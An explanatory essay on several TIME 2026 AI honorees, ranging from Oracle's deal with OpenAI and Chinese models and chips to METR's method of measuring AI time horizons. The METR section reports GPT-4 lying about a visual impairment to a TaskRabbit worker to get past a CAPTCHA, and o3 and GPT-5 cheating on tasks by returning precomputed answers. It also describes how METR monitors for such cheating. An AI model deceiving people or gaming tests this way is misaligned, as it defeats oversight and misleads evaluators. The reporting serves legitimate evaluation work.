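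Oracle's statement addresses only whether Oracle can pay for the buildings and processors. Investors also worry about whether OpenAI, which still loses money, can pay Oracle. If OpenAI asked for a lower price in 2028, Ellison would have to accept it or find other tenants for several gigawatts of computing, and only a few companies could use that much.

He does have some protection, because Oracle is selling from a strong position. When contracts for its processors expired in the quarter to August, Oracle renewed or resold every processor at 20% above the old price, although most were at least four years old. It also signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts that require no extra capital from Oracle, because customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware. OpenAI would also struggle to leave quickly, since a replacement for Abilene would take years to build.

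The two companies therefore depend heavily on each other, and neither has much power to tell the other what to do. Ellison's personal influence is clearer in the decision to sign. He owns roughly 40% of Oracle, and a hired chief executive would probably not have borrowed so much for one unprofitable customer without the support of a shareholder like him. If Oracle had declined, OpenAI would probably have found much of the capacity elsewhere, but more slowly and from several suppliers.

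### Investment

Pat Grady and Alfred Lin began leading Sequoia Capital in November 2025. The firm has invested in at least six companies whose leaders are on the list: OpenAI, SpaceX, Safe Superintelligence, Harvey, OpenEvidence and Ricursive. These investments help explain why informed people would name Grady and Lin, but they are weaker evidence that the two changed what any of the companies did.

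Promising AI startups have little trouble raising money. If Sequoia had turned down Harvey or OpenEvidence, another good firm would very likely have invested, perhaps a few months later or at a lower price. Sequoia's endorsement, which helps a young company hire people and attract other investors, is harder to replace than its money. Grady and Lin probably matter most to founders nobody else believes in yet, and least to OpenAI, which has many other investors.

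Sequoia has backed competing AI developers, including OpenAI, Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence, so a developer can no longer assume that Sequoia will refuse to fund its rivals. Venture capital firms traditionally avoided investing in direct competitors. In 2020, Sequoia gave up a $21 million stake in the payments startup Finix because Finix competed with Stripe, another of its investments.

The sums are small compared with the cost of data centers. In October 2025 Sequoia announced new funds of $950 million for young companies. Oracle raised about 20 times as much in November 2026 alone. Most of the money for data centers comes from large companies' profits and from lenders, who can also refuse to provide it.

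They came close to doing so in October. The yield on some CoreWeave bonds, the annual return buyers demand, rose above 16%, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). The price of insuring its debt implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. The true chance was probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk. But CoreWeave did change its plans, and its finance chief said in November that at current yields it didn't intend to issue more unsecured debt from the parent company through 2027.

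CoreWeave could still borrow through loans tied to its customers' contracts. It was arranging one at an expected interest rate of 7% to 7.5%, about half what its riskiest bonds paid. Lenders evidently trusted those customers to pay for their computing more than they trusted CoreWeave to manage its debts.

*AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) describes CoreWeave as something of an early warning for other AI investments. If lenders demanded 16% interest from every company that builds data centers with borrowed money, they would slow the growth of computing far more than Grady and Lin could by refusing to invest.

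## Honorees from China and other countries outside the United States

Ten honorees lead organizations that are in China or started there. American developers can usually get more chips by paying more, but Chinese developers often can't, because the United States and its allies restrict sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them.

| What they control | Honorees |
|---|---|
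| Models | Yang Zhilin (Moonshot AI), Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Liang Rubo (ByteDance), Eddie Wu (Alibaba) |
| Agents | Xiao Hong (Manus) |
| Chips | He Tingbo (Huawei), Liang Mong Song (SMIC) |
| Robots and cars | Deng Taihua (AgiBot), Stella Li (BYD) |
| State-backed research | Zhou Bowen (Shanghai AI Laboratory) |

The Chinese press counted 11 honorees of Chinese descent, down from 13 in 2025. They are these ten people and Fei-Fei Li, according to 智东西's *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面* (2026), which 凤凰网 carried. Of the 11, only Li and Liang Rubo had been on an earlier list.

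The article leaves out Hock Tan of Broadcom, who comes from an ethnic Chinese family in Malaysia, and Alfred Lin of Sequoia, who comes from Taiwan. A strict count by descent would include both and bring the total back to 13, so the apparent fall is very weak evidence that Chinese influence over AI has declined.

### How releasing a model's weights creates influence

Yang, Zhang and Wu run companies that publish the weights of major models. A foreign business that uses a closed Chinese model has to send its data to a Chinese company, which many businesses won't do. Open weights remove that obstacle:

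1. The developer publishes the model's parameters with a license.
2. A business abroad runs the model on its own computers, or rents it from a local cloud company.
3. It trains the model further on its own data, which costs far less than starting from nothing.
4. It sells the result, or publishes it for others to adapt again.

Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged that it based one of its top products on Kimi K2.5, a model from Yang's company, Moonshot, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, also develops models that compete with Moonshot's.

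Alibaba's Qwen models have probably spread furthest. Alibaba Cloud (2026) reports more than a billion downloads and 200,000 derivative models, and Alibaba (2026) names Airbnb and Pinterest among users. These totals somewhat overstate Qwen's reach, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly and many derivatives are only compressed copies. Cursor is better evidence of the influence of open weights, because its makers had the resources to choose carefully and still started from a Chinese model.

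Open models also lead competitors to imitate them. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. DeepSeek's founder isn't on the 2026 list, although this is one of the clearest cases of a Chinese developer influencing an American one.

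When Yang releases a model, he gives up power over the companies that use it, because he can't recall it. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2 requires only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name.

Wu is trying to get some of that power back. TIME's *Eddie Wu* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Alibaba now charges large businesses that sell access to its flagship Qwen3.8-Max. Some of them may switch to Kimi or Zhipu's GLM models as a result. The same competition limits each developer's influence. If Moonshot hadn't released K2.5, Cursor could have started from Qwen or GLM, perhaps with a slightly worse result. The Chinese open-weight developers therefore matter much more as a group than individually.

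Yang's own decisions still had large effects. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Moonshot dropped its K1 model to concentrate on K2. K2 had a trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2025. Moonshot raised $500 million at the end of 2025, and its valuation rose from about $8 billion during 2026. TIME's *Yang Zhilin* (2026) mentions rumors of a stock market listing at a $50 billion valuation.

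Liang Rubo's influence differs from Yang's because ByteDance keeps its strongest models closed. Its assistant, Doubao, had 345 million monthly users in March, which Campbell (2026), in *Liang Rubo*, attributes partly to its integration with Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Liang can change what all those users see with one update, which Yang can't do to the companies running Kimi. But anyone who took over ByteDance would also control Douyin, so most of this influence comes from Liang's position.

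### How good the Chinese models are

Several Chinese models came close to the best American ones in the summer of 2026 (Fortune, 2026; AI Magazine, *Top 10*, 2026; TIME, *Zhang Peng*, 2026).

| Model | Result | Who reported the result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Among the top three models, close to Anthropic's Fable 5 | Moonshot |
| Kimi K3 | First, ahead of Anthropic | Arena.AI |
| Qwen 3.8 | Second only to Fable 5 | Alibaba |
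| GLM-5.3 | 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, three points above Claude Opus 4.8 | Zhipu |
| GLM-5.2 | Equal to Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity work, at about a fifth of the cost | Zhipu |

Four of the five results come from the companies that make the models, and developers publicize the tests on which their models do well. Zhipu's comparison with Opus 4.8 is also less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic had already released the stronger Fable 5 when GLM-5.3 came out in August.

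Arena.AI is independent, but it measures users' preferences. Users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and Arena.AI turns the votes into a rating similar to a chess rating. On that scale, a ten-point lead means users prefer the higher-rated model's answer only about 51% of the time. Users can also prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. K3's first place is therefore good evidence that it was competitive, but weaker evidence that it was the most capable model.

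Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models in the autumn. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are still Chinese, and they are some months behind the best public American ones. Many customers will accept that lag. A company that summarizes insurance claims may prefer a model about as good as last spring's best at a fraction of the price, while one looking for security flaws in its own software probably wants the best model available.

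Some of the remaining gap may be hard to close. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training their models on the answers of a stronger one, in this case Claude. Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate but objects when competitors use it to acquire capabilities cheaply. If much of Kimi's ability comes from Claude, Yang's influence depends partly on Anthropic staying ahead and on Moonshot getting access to Anthropic's models.

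In response to K3, shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9% and Nvidia's fell 1.2%, according to Fortune (2026). Zhipu's fell by almost 30%. Share prices move for many reasons, but these falls suggest that investors expected Yang to take more business from another Chinese honoree than from American chip designers.

### Why SMIC's factories limit China's supply of AI chips

Huawei designs China's best-known AI processors, the Ascend series. TSMC of Taiwan made Huawei's advanced chips until 2020, when the US government barred factories that use American technology from doing so without a license. Huawei then turned to SMIC, where Liang Mong Song had led work on advanced manufacturing since 2017.

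A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each one, it coats a silicon wafer with light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it, and adds or removes material where the pattern allows. SMIC's bottleneck is the projection step, called lithography. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is approximately:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can use. The factor k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions.

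| Light | Wavelength | Aperture | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet | 193 nm | 1.35 | About 43 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | About 12 nm |

Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. According to Fortune (2026), the machines are widely considered essential for making cutting-edge chips.

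SMIC can still make finer features with deep ultraviolet light by printing one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Liang's engineers used this technique to make a 7-nanometer processor for a Huawei phone in 2023. TSMC had made its first 7-nanometer chips in much the same way.

The extra passes cost both chips and machine time. Suppose a processor has ten layers with fine detail, and every pass spoils 1% of the chips:

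- With one pass per layer, 0.99¹⁰ = 90% of the chips work.
- With four passes per layer, 0.99⁴⁰ = 67% work.

The four-pass wafers also occupy the machines four times as long. For the same machine time, SMIC would get only about 19% as many working chips. These numbers are illustrative and ignore the layers that need no fine detail, but they show why SMIC can make advanced chips and still struggle to make enough of them. The problem is worse for large AI processors than for phone chips, because each defect ruins more silicon.

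#### Huawei's workarounds

He Tingbo has led Huawei's chip development since 2003. When the United States began cutting Huawei off from suppliers in 2019, she told her staff that the backup chips they had spent years designing would go into use overnight, according to TIME's *He Tingbo* (2026).

Her company, Huawei, now compensates for weaker processors partly by connecting more of them. It plans a system with 8,192 processors, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, and a cluster of about 64 SuperPoDs with more than 520,000 processors. This approach can work well if the connections are fast enough, and China has plenty of electricity to run the extra hardware. But SMIC's limit matters more as a result, because matching an American cluster takes more chips.

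In May, He Tingbo also presented the Tau Scaling Law, a plan to improve chips by shortening the time signals take to cross them. A wire's delay depends on its resistance multiplied by its capacitance. Both grow with length, so halving a simple wire's length cuts its delay to about a quarter. Huawei calls its technique for shortening wires LogicFolding and expects it to give chips the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031.

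SMIC's shares rose more than 18% after the announcement, which makes sense because Huawei would still need SMIC to manufacture the chips. If folding a circuit means stacking one layer of transistors on another, as the name suggests, each chip might need more silicon. The 2031 density is a target that no one can check until Huawei has done several years of difficult engineering.

#### How much of the limit is Liang's

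SMIC's efforts to keep Liang suggest that he was hard to replace. In December 2020, the company appointed Chiang Shangyi, a former head of research at TSMC, as vice-chairman, which Che described in the South China Morning Post as a possible attempt to bring stability. Liang offered to resign because the board hadn't consulted him. SMIC persuaded him to stay, gave him an apartment worth more than $3 million, and raised his pay more than fourfold. Chiang left within a year.

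But SMIC may not be the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips every year. The United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, and if memory is the scarcest part, improving SMIC's manufacturing process won't increase the number of working systems. Chinese developers can also rent foreign chips in data centers abroad, and American rules on what Nvidia can sell to China have changed repeatedly.

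The shortage probably affects the number of users and experiments more than it prevents any single training run. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each one. A standard estimate of the computation is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

Ten thousand good AI chips could do that in about nine days. Serving hundreds of millions of Doubao users requires chips every day, and the many failed experiments behind a successful model also require them.

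Zhang Peng is moving Zhipu toward Chinese hardware, which will make his models depend on He's designs and Liang's factories. Zhipu has trained GLM-Image, a nine-billion-parameter model, on Huawei processors. GLM-Image is far smaller than a frontier model, so its training is only modest evidence that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's.

### Manus and the Chinese government

Xiao Hong's company, Manus, makes an AI agent that gives a language model a virtual computer, lets it take an action, shows it the result, and repeats until the task is done. Manus built the agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to Innovators Under 35's *Yichao “Peak” Ji* (2025). Manus had published no code or weights when Fortune (2025) covered its launch in March, so outsiders couldn't build on its work as they could on Kimi.

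The product grew quickly anyway. By late 2025 Manus had more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion to $3 billion. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore by then, but in April 2026 a Chinese government commission still ordered the companies to undo the sale (Stokel-Walker, *Xiao Hong*, 2026). The authorities summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao to Beijing and stopped them from leaving China. By July, Tencent and other former investors were discussing buying Manus back.

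Xiao represents a major story that he doesn't control. Officials in Beijing decided whether he could sell his company and whether he could travel. Stokel-Walker calls him a warning to Chinese founders who want American capital. Those decisions, rather than anything Xiao did, may well change where such founders incorporate and who they raise money from.

Zhou Bowen has a more cooperative relationship with the state. He directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a working group founded in March at TC260, the body that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Zhou Bowen* that the group is working on how to measure risks from frontier models.

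Technical standards can matter a lot in China because regulators use them to decide which products to allow. In 2024, for example, TC260 issued a document telling developers to test their chatbots with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and officials have relied on it when reviewing chatbots for public release. If Zhou's group recommended a test for whether a model helps with cyberattacks, every large Chinese developer might have to run it. He probably has real influence over details such as which tests count and what score is acceptable, but senior officials will decide how strictly to enforce the standards.

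Zhou also thinks China and the United States could share testing methods and incident reports without having the same laws. That seems much more achievable than shared regulation, though American officials would still have to agree.

### Robots and cars

According to *Deng Taihua* (Campbell, 2026), AgiBot shipped 5,100 robots in 2025 and competes with Unitree to be the world's largest maker of humanoids. Its GO-2 model plans a sequence of intended actions and then works out the motor commands, whereas many earlier models go straight from an instruction to movement. Deng wants robots to do reliable work in factories and hotels rather than perform choreographed shows. His absence would probably delay that only slightly, because AgiBot has a rival of similar size in the same country.

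BYD already has AI in millions of vehicles. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 BYD offered its driver-assistance system, God's Eye, in more than 20 models, including one that cost less than $10,000. Geely's shares fell 10% and Xpeng's fell 9%, presumably because investors expected both companies would have to include similar features at no extra charge.

By August 2026, BYD was training its driving model on data from 3.15 million cars, which together cover more than 200 million kilometers a day. A company with a small fleet can't easily collect that much. In *Stella Li*, Campbell (2026) attributes the expansion to Li's leadership. But BYD's founder and chairman, Wang Chuanfu, presented the 2025 decision, and Li is best known for running the company's business abroad. BYD clearly influences how ordinary drivers encounter AI, but Li's personal share of that influence is harder to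 establish.

### What a smaller national developer can change

Vivek Raghavan in India and Uljan Sharka in Italy promote sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or company can control without depending on foreign suppliers. Raghavan, who earlier worked on India's digital identity system, Aadhaar, co-founded Sarvam AI, which launched a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026. He told Outlook Business that the company wants to show that Indians can build world-class models. *Vivek Raghavan, Co-founder, Sarvam AI* (Zarabi, 2026) describes the larger aim as strategic autonomy for India.

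Kimi K3 has about 27 times as many parameters, so Sarvam is unlikely to affect the frontier, but it can still improve the terms on which India gets AI. Suppose a ministry values an American model at $100 million a year. If the ministry has no alternative, the supplier can charge up to $100 million. If Sarvam offers a weaker model worth $60 million to the ministry for $10 million, the ministry would gain $50 million by choosing it, so the American company can't charge more than $50 million. Sarvam's offer would save the ministry a lot of money even if Sarvam didn't win the contract.

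Chinese open-weight models weaken this argument. If the ministry could run Qwen for $10 million and get $80 million of value from it, the American company couldn't charge more than $30 million, with or without Sarvam. Sarvam's influence on the price then depends on India refusing to use Chinese models. India has banned hundreds of Chinese apps since 2020, but in January 2025 its technology minister said the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

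Sarvam has a better case in languages that large developers neglect. An American company has strong reasons to serve Hindi speakers well, but weaker reasons to serve speakers of Santali or Bodo. Even for those languages, a developer can start from someone else's open model, as Sarvam did in 2025 when it adapted one from the French company Mistral.

Sarvam and Sharka's company, Domyn, both depend on American hardware. Sarvam trained on 4,096 Nvidia chips that it got through an Indian government program, according to the anonymous site LabIndex. Domyn (2026) says it leads a European frontier model program called EUROPA and is building Europe's largest supercomputer, but it also relies on Nvidia processors. Owning a model protects a bank or government if a supplier changes its prices or withdraws a product, but not if the United States restricts the next generation of chips.

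#### Courts, clinics and drones

Utkarsh Saxena's technology is less ambitious than Raghavan's, but he may have more influence over one specific institution, India's courts. India has more than 50 million pending court cases, and many judges outside the big cities still write down testimony by hand, according to Blavatnik School of Government's *Utkarsh Saxena* (2026). Saxena's nonprofit, Adalat AI, makes speech recognition software for Indian languages and legal terms. It has reached more than 6,000 judges in 11 states, Business Today (2026) reports, and the high court of Andhra Pradesh announced that district courts across the state would adopt it from October.

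The DRK Foundation's *Adalat AI* page claims the technology shortens cases by 30% to 50%. The foundation funds the project, and its figure is probably too high for the court system as a whole. If recording testimony takes 20% of a case's time, even instant transcription can't save more than 20%. Absent lawyers, missing witnesses and unfilled judgeships also delay cases. But courts had left the problem alone for decades, and no large AI company was rushing to solve it, so without Saxena many of these judges would probably still be writing by hand.

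Moustapha Cissé's startup in Senegal, Kera Health Platforms, connects patients, doctors, pharmacies and insurers so they can exchange medical records. He told the International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank, that Africa can't train health workers fast enough for its growing population (*Interview with Moustapha Cissé*, 2024). The IFC has invested in Kera, but Kera is still small. StartupList Africa's *Kera* page lists $10 million in funding and 11 to 50 employees.

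His teaching has probably mattered more so far. Cissé founded the African Master's in Machine Intelligence. AIMS Senegal's *AIMS Network Celebrates Moustapha Cissé’s Inclusion in the TIME100* (2026) focuses largely on that program, while noting that TIME highlighted Kera. Graduates can work on problems Cissé has never heard of, in countries where Kera doesn't operate. Some would have studied AI abroad without the program, but others couldn't have afforded to.

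Valerii Borovyk's Ukrainian company, First Contact, makes drones. Reports identified its Osa model as the drone that Ukraine's security service smuggled into Russia and used against bomber bases in June 2025. The service said the drones could use AI to follow a planned route if they lost their signal. The attack greatly influenced how armies think about cheap drones, but the service planned it. Ukraine has hundreds of other drone makers, so Borovyk's own influence depends on whether the Osa could do something their drones couldn't.

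## Beth Barnes and the testing of AI models

Beth Barnes has less direct influence over AI developers than the honorees who train models or sell chips. Her nonprofit, METR, evaluates AI models but cannot block their release, and it usually needs the developer's permission to examine a model before the public gets it.

### From OpenAI to METR

Barnes worked at DeepMind on forecasting progress in neural networks, then at OpenAI, where she helped develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for misaligned behavior before release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes* page. She left OpenAI in 2022. TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2024) quotes her as saying that a big factor in her leaving was being able to talk to policymakers and other labs "without having the lab's comms people having strong opinions".

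She then built an evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who had also left OpenAI. The team became a separate organization, METR, in late 2023.

By then it was known for a test in which GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a visual impairment. TIME took this as proof that GPT-4 can deceive people on purpose. But the researchers had to give the model a hint about how to evade the CAPTCHA, so the test is better evidence that GPT-4 could tell a useful lie than that it could carry out a scheme alone.

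TIME first listed Barnes in 2024, in its Thinkers category. Harry Booth wrote her profile. He had joined the magazine through a fellowship funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, as TIME disclosed with the list. Open Philanthropy was also one of the largest funders of AI safety research, so Booth may have been quicker than other reporters to notice an evaluator like Barnes.

Barnes had a much stronger case for inclusion by the time TIME listed her again in August 2026. METR's chart of its main measure of AI progress had become one of the best known in the field, and the group was about to publish an investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents.

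### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR wanted a number that could compare very weak models with very strong ones. An ordinary test can't do this for long, because scores on it rise from nearly zero to nearly perfect as models improve.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method, which works like this:

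1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original set had 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One takes a person three seconds (picking out which of four files is a shell script), another nine minutes (fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation), and another eight hours (making a program for testing stock trades run much faster).
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks, and time them. METR collected more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
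3. Run the model on each task about eight times, and score every run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how much the success rate falls each time the task doubles in length. Because the formula uses a logarithm, going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as much as going from 10 hours to 20.

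Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. To find its 80% horizon, note that an 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The task therefore has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes. The same curve gives the model's chances at other lengths:

| Length of task for a person | Model's chance of success |
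|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

A model with a one-hour 50% horizon still fails one time in five on tasks a person finishes in 12 minutes. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, close to the fivefold gap in this example. If the curve held for much shorter tasks, the example model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 18 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

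METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. People often misread the time horizon as how long a model can work by itself.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks on which the model's reliability varies. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks are in the reliable third can get much more out of the model than its time horizon would lead them to expect.

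### From two seconds to a work week

In the March 2025 paper, which it later updated to include OpenAI's o3, METR estimated that time horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and dropping 15 that were confusing, easy to cheat on or badly scored. It also corrected 53 others. The revision lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones, so progress looked faster. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 131 days on the revised set, compared with 165 on the old one.

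| Model | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The Opus 4.6 estimate comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered that prediction much too cautious.

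On November 20, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which Barnes co-wrote. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

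The same update includes tasks that a computer can't score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are decent evidence that models are weaker at judgment than at coding, although the first partly depends on the taste of METR's staff.

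### How far to trust the numbers

The estimates are least certain for the most capable models, the ones people most want to know about. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, which is why the top of the range for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom. In May 2026, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks was unreliable.

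The trend is much more robust than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more. METR's method uses only successful human attempts, but people failed nearly half of their attempts on the two sets with longer tasks. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

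Equal multiples may not represent equal progress, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. A model can therefore extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who fits a straight line through the whole history treats these increases as equal.

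Models also cheat. On one METR task in 2025, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but instead it found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed. METR (2025) detected many cases of cheating by GPT-5. METR now uses AI models and keywords to search its runs for cheating, and several people review whatever looks suspicious. This probably catches most crude tricks, but a stronger model may cheat in ways that the reviewers don't recognize.

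More generally, a model can pass a test without doing useful work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study in which maintainers of software projects said they would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. METR's human times also come from people who are new to the code. On a small set of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor ten hours might therefore take a maintainer between half an hour and two hours, and a model that completes it saves the maintainer only that much time.

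*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, which other people made by converting scores on a general capability index into METR horizons. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also suggests that the horizons overstate what models can do in real work. Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

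The time horizon is therefore a good measure of how quickly AI is improving at well-defined software tasks, but it doesn't reliably show how much of a person's job AI can do.

### The developer trial

METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on work directly. In early 2025 it ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected to be 24% faster with it, and even afterward they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

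The finding of a slowdown is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models sped developers up. METR also concluded that the method no longer worked, because some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Many were also running several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

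Holding back tasks can distort the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them but not the others. AI would save 5 of the 20 hours, or 25%. If she keeps four of the five tasks AI speeds up out of the trial because she doesn't want to risk having to do them by hand, AI would save only 1 of the remaining 12 hours, or 8%.

METR's latest pilot avoids this by giving every participant the same task and an AI model to help with it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot doesn't measure the gain over using no AI. It also covers only one task, which is easy to score, so the gain may be smaller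 on research that requires more judgment.

The 2025 trial still mattered because it showed that developers can be badly wrong about whether AI is helping them. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them are somewhat suspect for the same reason.

### Influence without a veto

METR has no enforcement power, so it relies on developers for access and on developers, governments and the public to act on its findings. It says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they do give it free use of their models. Companies therefore can't pressure METR by withholding fees, but one that dislikes its findings can still refuse to cooperate next time.

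METR has gained much deeper access to AI companies since the CAPTCHA test. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions intended to reveal whether METR's results might be misleading. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

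METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This arrangement seems reasonable, because without it the public would have had only Anthropic's word. But readers now have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see, so METR's reputation matters more than it did when anyone could check its data.

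#### What developers do with the results

Barnes may have influenced developers most through a policy rather than a test. In summer 2023 she worked with Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge to pause development beyond certain thresholds until the company had suitable evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do the same. Such policies help evaluators a lot because the companies have said they will act on test results.

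But companies can change their own policies. Anthropic's stock filing suggests it won't slow down unless the whole industry does, a much weaker commitment than the original pledge.

Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it defines as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra didn't work on the report or see the full version.

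METR's finding makes it harder for Anthropic to put off that conclusion, since journalists and investors can now compare the two documents. But Anthropic had raised the possibility before METR published anything, so it might well have acknowledged the acceleration without METR. Anthropic also wrote the threshold and decides what to do after reaching it.

OpenAI and Google now release task horizons for their own internal work, which is better evidence of METR's influence. Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of comparing AI with human working time to earlier proposals by the researcher Richard Ngo and others. METR did the expensive part, which was paying people for thousands of hours of work to get data for the comparison. Without METR, another group would probably have done this, perhaps a year or two later, and each developer might have chosen a measure that made its own models look good.

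#### What governments do with them

METR has worked with the US and British governments' AI testing institutes, and it now runs its tests on software that the British institute built. The *International AI Safety Report*, which dozens of governments support, has used METR's time horizons to explain how quickly AI agents are improving. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI calls for developers of the riskiest models to use outside evaluators in most cases, which should make it harder for a company to exclude them all.

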